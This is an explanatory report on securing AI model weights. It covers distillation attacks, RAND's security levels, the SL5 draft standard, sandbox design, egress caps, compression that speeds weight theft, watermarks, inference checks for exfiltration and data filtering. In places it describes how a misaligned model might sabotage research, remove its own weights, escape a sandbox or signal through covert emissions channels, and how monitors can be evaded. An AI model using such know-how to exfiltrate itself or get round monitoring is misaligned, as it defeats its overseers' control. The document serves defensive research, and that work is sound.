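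In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, FBI and CISA accused six China-based companies of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). A month later, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut data harvesting by 90 to 99 per cent. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reported that Anthropic had restricted access to Claude's intermediate reasoning steps, which are especially useful for training, and had banned tens of thousands of accounts. Anthropic named Z.ai among the companies that had tried to distil Claude. Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

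Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders cannot check its attributions. Counts of exchanges don't show how much of a rival's ability came from Claude, although Anthropic says that the rivals' progress depends "in significant part" on such extraction. China rejects the accusations. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) notes that American companies arguably trained their own models on pirated books and scraped web pages. It also reports that foreign developers buy logs of other people's conversations, held through legitimate accounts. A seller's account may look normal, so bans and pattern detection would often miss these sales.

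Kimi K3.1 Pro came out three weeks after Anthropic announced its results, too soon to show whether the new defences slow rivals down. If they do, open models should fall further behind during 2027. Anthropic also argues that distillation strengthens the case for limiting China's access to chips, because extraction on this scale needs advanced hardware. This argument is more convincing for long training runs in which the stronger model grades the weaker model's output than for simple fine-tuning, which takes far less compute.

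### How well the comparison with older software holds

The encryption program PGP fitted on a floppy disk and ran on a home computer. Someone who downloads the AI model Kimi K3 at home can store it but lacks the data-centre chips to run it well. Controlling hardware could therefore limit the use of a leaked model, which was never possible with encryption software.

But people can rent the hardware. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at advertised prices. Scarce chips limit how many copies can run at once, but they don't stop an individual from running a single copy. A government could ask cloud companies to look for dangerous use, much as it used licensing against spyware sellers, but this would not cover people who own suitable machines.

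The difference in hardware is also shrinking, as compression makes weights smaller and chips get cheaper. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year or less. If that still holds, by the end of 2027 a home computer will be able to run a model comparable to the best of late 2026. The comparison is based on test scores and may not extend to every dangerous ability, but a regulator that relied on the size of today's models should expect its control to weaken quickly.

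Stolen weights also go out of date faster than older software did. DeCSS worked on ordinary DVDs for as long as studios sold them, whereas a model loses its lead within months. Losing that lead makes the model less valuable to a commercial rival. It matters less to someone who wants to attack a hospital, because the model can still do everything it could on the day of the theft and becomes less useful only if defences improve.

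Restrictions on frontier models have one advantage over the old encryption rules, because few organisations can train such a model. Any competent team could write an encryption program from published papers, so American law could not control the supply. A rule that covered every frontier developer, including those in China, might control the supply of new models for a time, but if it covered only American companies, Moonshot and Z.ai could still publish theirs a few months later.

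Several of the leaks also began with a single holder who failed to protect a secret. One company's software exposed a DVD key, an intruder copied the contents of Hacking Team's servers, and one of the people Meta had approved probably leaked the LLaMA weights. Laws could afterwards punish or discourage some uses of the copies, but they could not retrieve them.

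## Security designs for keeping models and weights inside

Nobody can recall a copied file, so a developer that wants to keep control of its model has to stop the first copy from leaving. A criminal, an employee or a foreign intelligence service might steal the model. The AI system itself might also gain access to machines or data that its developer meant to keep off limits. Engineers have designed defences against both dangers in some detail, but they have not yet built the strongest ones or tested them against the attackers they are meant to stop.

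### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American non-profit research organisation RAND, is the source of the usual vocabulary. It draws on interviews with more than 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and lists 38 attack vectors, or ways for a thief to get closer to the weights. These include guessing passwords, bribing employees, picking up a computer's electromagnetic emissions and breaking in with weapons. Most of these have precedents, and some are cheap. A $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

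RAND divided attackers into five classes by the people, time and money available for a single operation. Experts scored how feasible each attack would be for each class. RAND then defined five security levels, one for each class, and assigned each defence to the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly carry out the attack it blocks. Each level adds to the requirements of the one before.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Resources for one operation | One requirement |
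|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Staff need more than a password to log in |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Only servers hold the weights, never laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
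| SL4 | Leading intelligence agencies in their ordinary operations | 100 people, one year, $10 million | Hardware limits how fast data can leave the weight storage |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Except when serving customers, the weights stay on a completely isolated network |

RAND grouped insiders with criminal syndicates because stopping either takes a similar effort. An insider has far less money and skill but starts with access. States may know of software flaws that nobody else has found, so the higher security levels require independent layers of defence, with two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. In 2024 RAND judged that no developer could yet achieve SL5 and that developers would probably need help from national security agencies to do so.

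The levels rest on expert judgement rather than trials. The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top levels. Some thought SL3 measures would already stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. The absence of known breaches doesn't show who is right. Most long-running intrusions by skilled groups go undiscovered for years, so a developer could have its weights stolen and still believe it had the only copies.

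### The draft standard for SL5

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* what a developer would have to build to reach the top level. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit whose technical side includes about 100 specialists from AI companies, government and data-centre firms. They thank the head of security at OpenAI and the deputy head at Anthropic, among others, though neither necessarily endorses the document. Version 0.1, from March 2026, covers only measures that take years to prepare. The group wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to adopt SL5 within six months of deciding to.

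The design assumes the adversary in the bottom row of the table, which has skills years ahead of anything public and access that a state has built up over decades. The design's most drastic feature is an air-gapped network, which has no connection to any outside network. Staff could train and use models on it, but customers could not reach them over the internet, so a company that depends on selling a chatbot could not keep that chatbot's weights there. This limit is acceptable because the design is mainly intended for a company whose AI is close to doing all of the company's AI research. Thiergart and colleagues expect a model that automates research to be worth more inside the company than on sale.

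The air-gapped network contains weight enclaves, the only places where systems may use the weights directly. Each enclave must fit inside one building, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. Engineers can't run commands interactively inside an enclave. They must test and cryptographically sign every program before it enters, and the machines run only signed programs. AI-designed experiments run elsewhere on the air-gapped network, on confined machines with few privileges. A program that broke out of one of those machines would still have to get through an enclave's boundary to reach any weights.

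Hardware at that boundary also enforces an egress limit, a cap on how fast data can leave. The cap should make stealing the weights over the network impractically slow, even if nobody notices the attempt. Section 3.9 of the draft gives no figure and leaves each developer to choose a cap based on its model's size and the attackers it fears. The exact thresholds are still an open question. The method works only if the weights are much larger than the output people need. To save bandwidth, a developer can strip a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, or analyse results inside the enclave and send out a summary. Anything too large for the cap has to travel on encrypted disks under guard.

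Some of RAND's experts had already thought such caps extremely useful and easy to work under, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work.

Traffic between buildings on the air-gapped network passes through at least two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose it. Any cable that carries enclave traffic out of the protected area also needs a hardened conduit and alarms, even though the data is encrypted.

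The buildings follow the American rules for rooms where officials handle the most sensitive intelligence. They have continuous walls, floors and ceilings, interlocking doors that admit one person at a time, no wireless devices, and no windows unless a safety code requires them. Metal shielding keeps radio emissions in, and the racks that hold the weights have a second shield that cuts signal power by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion. Spies can extract information from these emissions, and Thiergart and colleagues write that an advanced AI might deliberately vary them to communicate, which would be a covert channel of the kind Lampson described in 1973.

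Two authorised people must be present in the protected area at all times, and anyone without the highest of five internal clearances needs an escort. Operations on the weights also require two approvals, at least one from a person with that clearance. A bribed or blackmailed employee should therefore be unable to remove anything alone.

A private company can't vet its staff as thoroughly as a government can, and privacy laws in states such as California and Illinois may restrict how closely it monitors them. Thiergart and colleagues think adequate vetting may need government help or new legal powers. They also want developers to screen all outside data for hidden attacks on the AI, but concede that the best available detectors don't work against sophisticated opponents.

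Training across several sites may be impossible, because chips training one model together must constantly exchange large updates, and the design requires large transfers between enclaves to go on physical disks. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that the sites could train separately, with a courier bringing their updates together once a day. They aren't sure that even doubly encrypted long-distance links could withstand an attack by a state.

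Thiergart and colleagues give less attention in this version to the threat from the AI itself. They treat a misaligned model, one with goals its developers did not intend, as a kind of insider that might sabotage research or remove its own weights. They leave measures aimed specifically at such a model for later versions, though many defences against spies would hinder it too.

### Confidential computing and attestation

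A developer can encrypt weights while they are stored or being transferred, but a chip normally has to decrypt them before it can calculate with them. Anyone who controls the computer could then copy them. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by having the processor set aside a region of memory that neither the administrator nor the rest of the machine, including the operating system, can read.

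The owner of the weights also has to know that the distant chip is really protected in this way. This is the purpose of attestation, a signed statement by the chip about its identity and software. In the arrangement that Thiergart and colleagues want for AI accelerators, the specialised chips that run the models, it works roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret identity key into each chip, where the host computer cannot read it.
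2. When the chip starts, it records a cryptographic fingerprint of the firmware, the built-in software that controls it, and signs the record with a protected key.
3. The owner of the weights checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the fingerprint matches an approved version.
4. Only then does the owner send the encrypted weights and allow the chip to unlock them.
5. The chip shuts the host out of the relevant memory before it decrypts anything, and encrypts whatever leaves before it lets the host back in.

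Everyone who relies on these chips has to trust the manufacturer, which installs the identity keys and signs the firmware that carries out all the other protections. If a spy stole the manufacturer's signing key, or a government compelled the company to use it, the chip would accept hostile firmware as genuine. Someone who altered the design in the factory could install a back door that bypasses every check. An American company may accept that risk with an American supplier, but a rival state would find it harder to accept, which affects proposals for chips that enforce treaty rules.

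Physical access is a more immediate weakness. Manufacturers of commercial chips do not promise security against physical attacks, such as those a thief could carry out on a stolen chip in a laboratory. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators also depend on a protected region in a separate processor to isolate their memory and check their code, which gives an attacker another component to target. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators that control their own isolation, encrypt the traffic between chips, detect tampering, and perhaps erase their secrets in response.

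Attestation identifies the software on a chip but doesn't show that the software is safe, so someone has to examine the approved version first. Even then, an attacker who controls the host might combine approved operations in an order that leaks data, and current products can't prevent this. Possible remedies are firmware that accepts only an approved sequence, or larger blocks of code that engineers have checked as a whole. It is still unclear whether either is practical for ordinary training and research.

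RAND's experts agreed strongly that confidential computing was the next step for protecting weights. RAND placed it at SL4 and in mid-2024 considered it not yet ready for production.

### The layers of a sandbox

Weight enclaves protect the file that holds a model's weights, but an AI agent can do harm without moving its weights. Developers testing an agent therefore also need a sandbox around where its commands run. Good designs assume that each layer of protection will sometimes fail.

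The sandbox should start with separate machines. A virtual machine, which is a software imitation of a computer, keeps programs apart cheaply, but several usually share one physical computer and depend on the same software to divide it. Dedicated hardware removes that dependence for dangerous tests. Either way, the test machines should hold no weights, customer data or other secrets, so that an agent that escapes its own program gains little.

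Inside the machine, the agent should have only the access its task requires. Security engineers call this least privilege, and RAND asks for it starting at SL1. An agent that repairs one program doesn't need to read the company's other code, and it should never be able to change the settings of its own sandbox. At SL4, RAND adds a strict list of the applications that may run, especially in sandboxes.

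Firewalls should also deny all outbound connections by default, because a firewall that blocks only known dangerous addresses lets through any that its owner forgot to list. The remaining risk lies in the exceptions, since a permitted server may itself pass requests to the internet. Developers can reduce the number of exceptions. Agents often need to download standard software, and a developer can put a checked copy inside the sandbox instead of allowing a connection to the original source.

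Agents also need credentials, the passwords and digital keys that give access to other systems. An agent with a permanent administrator's key can undo every other restriction, so each credential should work for only one task and expire within minutes or hours. A key that an agent copies, or finds where an engineer left it, then soon becomes useless.

Logs of the agent's actions have to be kept outside its reach, on a system where the sandbox can add entries but not alter old ones. RAND requires hardware protection for monitoring logs at SL4, along with automatic alerts for unusual activity. Without alerts, logs may only help investigators afterwards, since an agent can take thousands of steps before a person reads them.

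The shutdown path needs the same independence. An operator should be able to cut the power or the network from a separate system, using credentials that have never been inside the sandbox. A stop command that relies on the agent's own software is much weaker, because the agent may be able to change that software. The operator also has to cancel the agent's credentials and stop any programs it has started on other machines. A cautious developer would make the system stop automatically when the log feed fails, and would rehearse a shutdown before needing one.

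Layers of security give much less protection than their number suggests if one mistake can disable several of them. For example, a single administrator account might control the firewall, the logs and the off switch. Engineers also weaken these layers for convenience, as when they open an exception for one experiment and forget to close it. In 2026, agents got out of sandboxes at leading companies.

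### Protecting ideas as well as files

Keeping the weights secret doesn't stop a rival from learning how to make similar ones. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026), Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues extended RAND's scheme to the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. They drew on a workshop and interviews with 20 experts and identified 44 attack vectors, six of them specific to ideas. The additions include drawing secrets out of people in conversation, recruiting former employees for what they know, and reading a screen over someone's shoulder.

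A file of weights has a definite location and is too large for anyone to memorise, whereas an idea can be in source code, a design document, a chat message and several researchers' heads at the same time. Some of the most valuable ideas are also very short. The workshop participants pointed out that the attention mechanism behind today's language models could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. No egress limit would catch such a leak, and no missing file or unusual traffic would alert the company.

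A thief who steals weights gets a working model at once, but only that model, while one who steals a better training method can use it to improve every model they make afterwards, if they have the necessary chips, data and engineers. Leaks of such methods would also make a compute threshold go out of date sooner.

The five insight security levels match RAND's five classes of attacker. Compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that few people have all of it, becomes stricter at each level after the first. At the second level, teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it. The third brings formal compartments with code names, separate confidentiality agreements and monitoring of what passes between them. At the fourth, encryption separates the compartments, and staff face travel rules and searches when they leave. The fifth bars anyone from working in more than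 one of the most sensitive compartments, bans remote work and may involve living quarters on site.

Such rules conflict with how research is done, because new methods often come from combining ideas from several teams. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect this conflict to be greater than it is for weights, and leave developers to decide which ideas are worth protecting. Simpler measures are still worthwhile. The experts rated exposed passwords, former employees and badly configured systems as feasible routes even for amateurs, so ordinary good practice would close some of the easiest routes. A newer route is an internal AI coding assistant with access to everything, which may reveal one team's secrets to another.

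### The levels developers have reached

*Closing the AI Security Gap* rates the security of frontier AI companies as broadly equivalent to SL3, enough to disrupt criminal syndicates and insiders but not states. It also lists lapses that suggest even this rating is too high. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology, a kind of loss that weight security does not prevent. A more recent group of incidents affected Anthropic.

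Companies' plans have mostly aimed below SL5. According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a comparison of earlier plans, only Anthropic said it wanted to protect its models against states, and it did not seem on course to do so in time. Google DeepMind planned for SL4 at most, and only for AI that could fully automate AI research at a competitive cost. OpenAI intended to write a stricter standard later, and xAI said nothing about future security.

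Sella Nevo, the lead researcher on RAND's 2024 study, was more critical. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, he pointed out that DeepMind's plan at the time required only SL2 for models that could give substantial help towards a mass-casualty event. He expects companies to spend too little on security because they would bear only part of the harm from a theft and fear falling behind rivals that do without the same protection.

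An outside rating or a company's plan cannot replace an inspection. A separate RAND study of how to check compliance describes government-enforced standards for high-risk developers, federal authorisation of companies that supply the government, certification by an industry group, and self-regulation with government support. The SL5 draft currently lets a company's security chief approve its buildings, and Thiergart and colleagues question whether this gives meaningful assurance. A foreign government would have even less reason to accept such an approval. Sending its own inspectors would conflict with the rules on access, and shielding against spies would also hide some signals that a treaty inspector might want to measure.

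### Whether to pay for security early

The strictest measures would slow research. Engineers would be unable to experiment freely and directly on the weights, large training runs might have to fit into one building, and much of the staff could no longer work from home. Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars and be owned by the government. RAND's experts disagreed most about measures that damage productivity and collaboration. A company that adopted such measures alone could fall behind competitors that didn't.

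Thiergart and colleagues reply that a developer cannot add some of these protections quickly. Chip designers have to include memory isolation and tamper protection before a design goes to the factory, and a new design takes years. Builders have to install a data centre's shielding during construction. Nevo therefore proposes developing the tools now without requiring anyone to use them yet, and argues that this would not in itself slow AI progress.

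This reply is convincing for chips and buildings but not for the whole standard. A company could introduce two-person approval or signed code much faster, so it has less reason to accept the inconvenience years in advance. Preparing a secure site also takes money and engineers away from ordinary ones. But preparing is much easier to bear than working under full SL5 rules, and much of the opposition is to working under those rules.

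The cheapest facility Nevo proposes is a small pilot site that can run models but not train them. It would test the designs and could also hold a model that turned out, after training, to be dangerous. Because running a model takes much less hardware than training it, such a site could be useful long before anyone finishes a full-scale one.

Even the early start may be too late for the systems that most need SL5. Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028 and a January 2026 estimate by Anthropic's chief executive that AI might build its successor on its own within one to two years. If either forecast is right, those systems could exist before any developer can provide SL5. Moving their weights into a secure building afterwards would protect them from later thieves but would not affect a copy that a foreign agency had already taken.

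## Experiments on copying, tracing and deleting weights

A company that sells access to a model has to send out the model's answers, so it cannot seal the model off completely, but it can limit how much data leaves each day. Researchers have recently tried to determine how long such a limit would delay someone copying the weights, whether a company could trace a copy that got out anyway, and whether any restriction would still work on that copy.

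### How long an egress limit holds

The calculation is a simple division. Suppose that a model takes up S gigabytes, that a thief can shrink it by a factor of c, and that the defender lets R gigabytes out per day. Removing the whole model then takes at least

T = S / (c × R) days.

This is a minimum, because it assumes the thief uses the entire daily allowance and leaves nothing for real customers. The table shows the result for a one-terabyte model and a cap of 5 gigabytes a day. The last column assumes that the defender has a 1 per cent chance of noticing the theft each day.

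| Compression | Data to remove | Time needed | Chance of noticing before the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 GB | 200 days | 87% |
| 16-fold | 62.5 GB | 12.5 days | 12% |
| 100-fold | 10 GB | 2 days | 2% |

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) uses a model of this kind to study the theft of a system about the size of GPT-4. It assumes only a 0.1 per cent chance of detection each day. At that rate even the 200-day theft would succeed about four times in five, so a cap does little good unless somebody is watching the traffic. The model leaves out the possibility that a thief who moves data faster is easier to catch. It also leaves out the computing needed to compress the weights on the victim's own machines, which the defender might notice.

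A defender can use the formula to calculate the cap that would give a chosen number of days. To get back to 200 days against 16-fold compression, the company in the example would have to lower its cap from 5 gigabytes a day to about 310 megabytes a day.

Customer demand limits how low the cap can go. Brown and colleagues estimate that an ordinary user consumes ten pages of text a day, or about 30 kilobytes, so a cap of 5 gigabytes would serve about 167,000 people. A service with 100 million daily users would send out 3 terabytes of text a day. That is three times the size of the model in the example, so a cap that high would give no protection by itself. The SL5 draft also requires a cap but avoids this problem because its isolated network serves no outside customers.

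Pictures and sound take up far more data than text. Half an hour of video takes up more than a gigabyte, roughly 37,500 times as much as the ten pages. Brown and colleagues suggest producing such material on separate machines, so that the servers holding the language model's weights send only text. They also cite the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who proposed strict upload limits in 2024 and suggested compressing the answers so that a company could set a lower limit without turning customers away.

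### How far weights can shrink

Companies already compress their models to run them more cheaply, but they stop at about a quarter of the original size because customers want good answers quickly. A thief could compress a stolen model further, because spending days retraining it before it works properly is still far cheaper than training a model from scratch. Brown and colleagues studied how small the file could get if such retraining is allowed.

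Brown and colleagues ran their main test on Qwen2-1.5B, a small open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba with 1.5 billion parameters. They reduced it to 1.15 bits per parameter, which they call 16-fold compression, although going from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold. They then retrained it on a billion tokens, about 0.01 per cent of the text Alibaba had used. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the original model scored 56.5 per cent and the restored model 54.9. As a control, they gave the same retraining to a model with random weights. It scored 25.6 per cent, about what guessing would give, so the knowledge in the restored model must have come from the compressed file.

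The knowledge test makes the result look somewhat better than it is. On ordinary web text, the restored model typically gave the correct next token about a third less probability than the original did. With a file half that size, its MMLU score dropped to 48.4.

The larger model they tested, Qwen2-7B, did worse. It has 7 billion parameters and scores 70.5 uncompressed. At 1.5 bits per parameter it scored 48.5 after retraining, losing almost half of its advantage over guessing. Brown and colleagues compare this with the 34.0 that an existing compression method achieved at the same size, which is a clear improvement. But somebody deciding whether to steal a model would compare the compressed version with the original. Qwen2-7B got only a twentieth as much retraining as the smaller model, which may explain much of the gap. Even at 3 bits per parameter, roughly a fivefold reduction in size, it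 scored five points below the original.

The figures above 100-fold have much weaker support. They come from Llama-3-70B, Meta's 70-billion-parameter model, which Brown and colleagues think might shrink 160-fold. The researchers found little difference between the restored weights and the originals, but lacked the resources to test whether the restored model could still answer questions. The two-day theft in the table is therefore an extrapolation, while the 12.5-day theft is supported by an experiment, though on a model nearly 2,000 times smaller than Kimi K3.

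Compression factors also depend on how many bits per parameter the starting file uses. Brown and colleagues count from 16, but Moonshot publishes Kimi K3 at about four. If the method worked as well on K3 as on the smallest Qwen model, the file would shrink from 1.56 terabytes to about 400 gigabytes, and stealing it at 5 gigabytes a day would take 80 days instead of 312. A developer that calculates from the size of the file it stores should therefore not divide that size by 16.

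Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by a few months, so a thief who compresses a stolen model so much that it loses a large part of its ability may end up with something no better than a model anyone can download for free.

### Making a stolen copy harder to assemble or easier to trace

Brown and colleagues tried three defences that alter the weights. The simplest was to retrain a model so that its weights resist compression. This made the weights only 3 to 10 per cent harder to compress, and the results were quite noisy. In the 16-fold example, that would add about a day at most.

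Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, suggested that a server could change a model's weights at regular intervals. This is possible because many different sets of weights can make a neural network behave identically. Pieces that a thief stole before and after a change would not fit together. Brown and colleagues found a way to undo the changes to a single layer of a small model with little computing power. Rebuilding a whole model was much harder, so the defence might still slow an attacker down, but they do not recommend relying on it.

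They were most hopeful about forensic watermarks, which are hidden patterns in the weights that record where and when a particular copy was in use. Their watermark held 128 bits, took a tenth of a second to add, and remained fully readable after further training on 1.2 million tokens. They did not test it against deliberate attempts to remove it. Its survival under light retraining is also weak evidence that it would survive the drastic compression described in the same paper.

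If a stolen copy of a model turns up in public or in a police seizure, a watermark in the weights can show which data centre leaked it and roughly when. In the LLaMA case, Meta could have identified who passed the weights on if each researcher's copy had carried a different watermark. A watermark does not stop a thief from running the model, and the owner needs the weights to read it, so it would not reveal a copy on a foreign intelligence service's own servers. It is still worth the small effort, and it might deter an insider who expects the file to surface eventually.

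### Checking answers by recomputing them

An egress limit treats all outgoing data alike. A company with millions of customers also needs a way to detect whether an intruder who controls a server has hidden pieces of the weights in the answers it sends out. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, proposed checking for this by repeating part of the inference on a machine the intruder does not control.

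The method relies on the way a language model writes. For each position, the model calculates a probability for every possible token, and a separate step picks one with the help of a random number. Those numbers are generated from a starting value called a seed. If the company records the seed, then the same prompt, weights and seed should produce the same answer again. An intruder who smuggles data out in an answer has to change some of the tokens. The check therefore runs as follows:

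1. The company logs every prompt, answer and seed in a record that nobody can alter afterwards.
2. A trusted server draws a random sample of the logged answers, in a way that an intruder cannot predict.
3. For each position in an answer, it recalculates which token the model should have picked.
4. Staff investigate when the differences are too large or too frequent.

Checking an answer takes less computing time than generating it, because the trusted server already has the whole text and can examine all the positions at once instead of writing one token after another.

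Honest servers also produce some differences. Computers round off long calculations, and the rounding depends on the order of the additions, which changes with how busy the chips are. In the experiments, this left about 2 per cent of tokens uncertain. An intruder can hide data only where the check would accept more than one token, which limits how much can leak. If the check would accept k different tokens at a position, that position can carry at most log₂ k bits, the same limit that applies to an oracle choosing among k permitted answers. This limit holds for any method of encoding the data, known or unknown.

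Rinberg and colleagues tested four open-weight models on 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations. For one of the models, with 30 billion parameters, the check cut the possible leakage to less than 0.5 per cent. If a terabyte of answers leaves the data centre each day, stealing a one-terabyte model would then take over 200 days instead of one. But a thief who could compress the weights 16-fold would need only about 12.5 days, so the operator of a large service would want both this check and a tight cap.

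The rate of false flags is less clear. The abstract gives it as below one in a hundred, while the main text gives one in ten thousand. A service that produces and checks a billion tokens a day would get up to ten million false flags a day at the first rate and a hundred thousand at the second. Even a hundred thousand is too many for people to review one by one. Rinberg and colleagues left open how a company should combine the flags into an alarm.

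Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) took up that question in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*. Warr works at Anthropic and also co-wrote the earlier paper. When they turned the original rule into a running alarm that went off at the first serious flag, nearly all honest traffic triggered it. They replaced it with a monitor that adds up weak evidence over many answers and keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen level. In their tests, the monitor raised no false alarms and caught the less well-informed attackers within a few answers. It missed some very slow leaks by attackers who knew more about the system. Such leaks are probably too slow to steal a whole model, but they could still expose a small secret such as an encryption key.

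The scheme depends on three demanding assumptions: the intruder cannot reach the trusted server or the log, every outgoing message belongs to a recorded request, and there is no other way out, such as the covert channels that Lampson worried about. It also detects tampering only afterwards, unless the company holds answers back until they pass the check.

Another exception matters more for containing AI systems. The check recomputes the model's output and compares it with what the server sent, so it would find nothing wrong if the model itself wrote something it should not have. Rinberg and colleagues explicitly exclude a model whose intended behaviour is to reveal its weights. A model normally cannot read its own weights, so the better defence is to make sure it never gains access to them.

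### Restrictions that travel with the copy

All these measures protect the weights only while the developer holds them. Two others are meant to keep working after the file is copied elsewhere. A developer can encrypt the weights of a private model so that only particular chips can unlock them, or try to leave the dangerous knowledge out of a model it wants to publish.

Encryption makes a stolen weights file useless on other machines, provided that the chips keep their keys secret and nobody captures the weights while a chip is using them. Barnett notes that attackers might extract weights from secure hardware by measuring its physical behaviour, and that this would be much easier for a developer than for an outsider. Encryption is therefore a more convincing safeguard against a thief than against an owner who has promised a regulator or a rival state to keep the model on approved machines.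 It doesn't help with open-weight models, which have to run on anyone's hardware.

Developers have usually tried to make open-weight models safe by training the finished model to refuse dangerous requests or suppress dangerous knowledge, but this training is easy to reverse. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which they learn from trillions of tokens. Removing dangerous texts before pretraining should therefore work better than suppressing the knowledge later.

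For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. For some, they first removed training documents that might contain knowledge relevant to biological weapons. The strictest filter removed between 8 and 10 per cent of all documents, and the more selective version used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training. They then tested the models with questions about related but harmless biology, as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered ones on these questions and about as well on everything else.

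The team then tried to restore the knowledge by retraining the models. Earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps of retraining. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much retraining as the alternatives withstood in the same experiment. They also did not regain the knowledge when the team retrained them on unrelated Wikipedia articles, whereas the rival safeguard, applied after training, quickly stopped working. This matters because most people who adapt an open model mean no harm and could otherwise remove its protection by accident.

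But Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that reversing the filter with 10,000 steps would cost less than $100 in computing time. They add that this assumes whoever does this already has a suitable collection of texts and the skill to use it, which may be harder to get than the chips.

Maiwald and colleagues, working with AISI, ran experiments on models that learn from protein sequences instead of words. Biologists use these models to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. The researchers removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Performance on viral proteins fell, especially in the larger models, but performance on other proteins hardly changed. Much of the drop came from a single family of viruses, so the average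 overstates the effect on other viruses. Retraining the largest model on the missing data cost $47 to $79 and restored its ability to model viral sequences. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, this took less than half a per cent of the computing used to train the model originally.

Undoing the filtering took more effort in larger models, with three to six times as much needed for the largest as for the second largest. If that trend continued, filtering might be even harder to undo in models the size of Kimi K3, but nobody has shown that it is.

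*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) disputes the *Deep Ignorance* result. It argues that the measured resistance depends on how the file represents the model's numbers and may have little to do with the missing knowledge. The paper's retraining runs lasted only a few hundred steps, so they cast doubt on missing knowledge as the explanation but don't show how long the safeguard would last under a longer attack.

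In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to strengthen the protection by combining filtering with active suppression of the unwanted subject throughout pretraining, using medical knowledge as a harmless example. In a model with one billion parameters, recovering the lost knowledge took more than 20 times as much retraining text as after filtering alone. If the same factor applied to the *Deep Ignorance* models, the cost would rise from under $100 to perhaps $2,000. That would discourage a casual user but hardly a group seriously planning an attack.

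Filtering has a further limit that more resistance to retraining would not fix. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example by a search tool. Adding a second safeguard helped, but no combination held when the team both retrained the model and supplied the information. This limit matters less because a person who can find the right document can also read it without a model. Filtering is probably most valuable for knowledge that is scattered or hard to find, and for making a model less helpful to people with little expertise. I would treat it as an easy first layer of protection that developers of open models have few reasons to omit, but not as grounds for publishing a model that would be dangerous without it.

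### Why nobody can prove deletion

If a model turns out to be too dangerous to keep, a government might order the developer to delete it. The developer could delete the model and still be unable to prove that it had done so.

Deletion is hard to verify partly because ordinary training makes many copies of the weights. If one copy took up 100 chips, a run on 10,000 chips would hold 100 copies at any moment, in addition to the saved checkpoints that let the developer resume after a fault. There may also be backups, versions for testing and compressed versions for customers. An inspector can watch someone wipe every disk on a list, but can't tell from this whether other disks also hold copies.

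A stored copy also gives no sign of its existence, because it doesn't need the chips, electricity and cooling that an inspector might detect when a model is running. It can sit in a drawer for years. An inspector who finds nothing therefore cannot tell whether the developer is honest or has hidden a drive well.

The verifier would therefore need a complete history of where the weights had been, starting before training began. Barnett argues that even tamper-proof logs might not be enough, because someone could extract the weights from the hardware without leaving an entry.

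Encryption could make this task easier. If the weights had never left the chips unencrypted, destroying the key would make every stored copy unusable, including forgotten ones. The verifier would still have to trust that nobody had kept the key, which might be only 32 bytes long and fit on a slip of paper, and that no chip had leaked the decrypted weights. Both are easier to believe if the developer has been under inspection from the start than if it invites inspectors in afterwards.

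Watermarks can help expose a false claim of deletion. If a supposedly deleted model turned up years later with its watermark intact, investigators could tell where it came from. Unless a copy appears, though, they can't use the watermark to tell whether the model was deleted.

Barnett concludes that once a dangerous model exists, governments would at least have to monitor what its developer runs and watch for attempts to move the weights. This means tracking chips, which are easier to find than files. The monitoring would still come too late if someone had moved a copy elsewhere before it began.

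### Whether a model could copy itself

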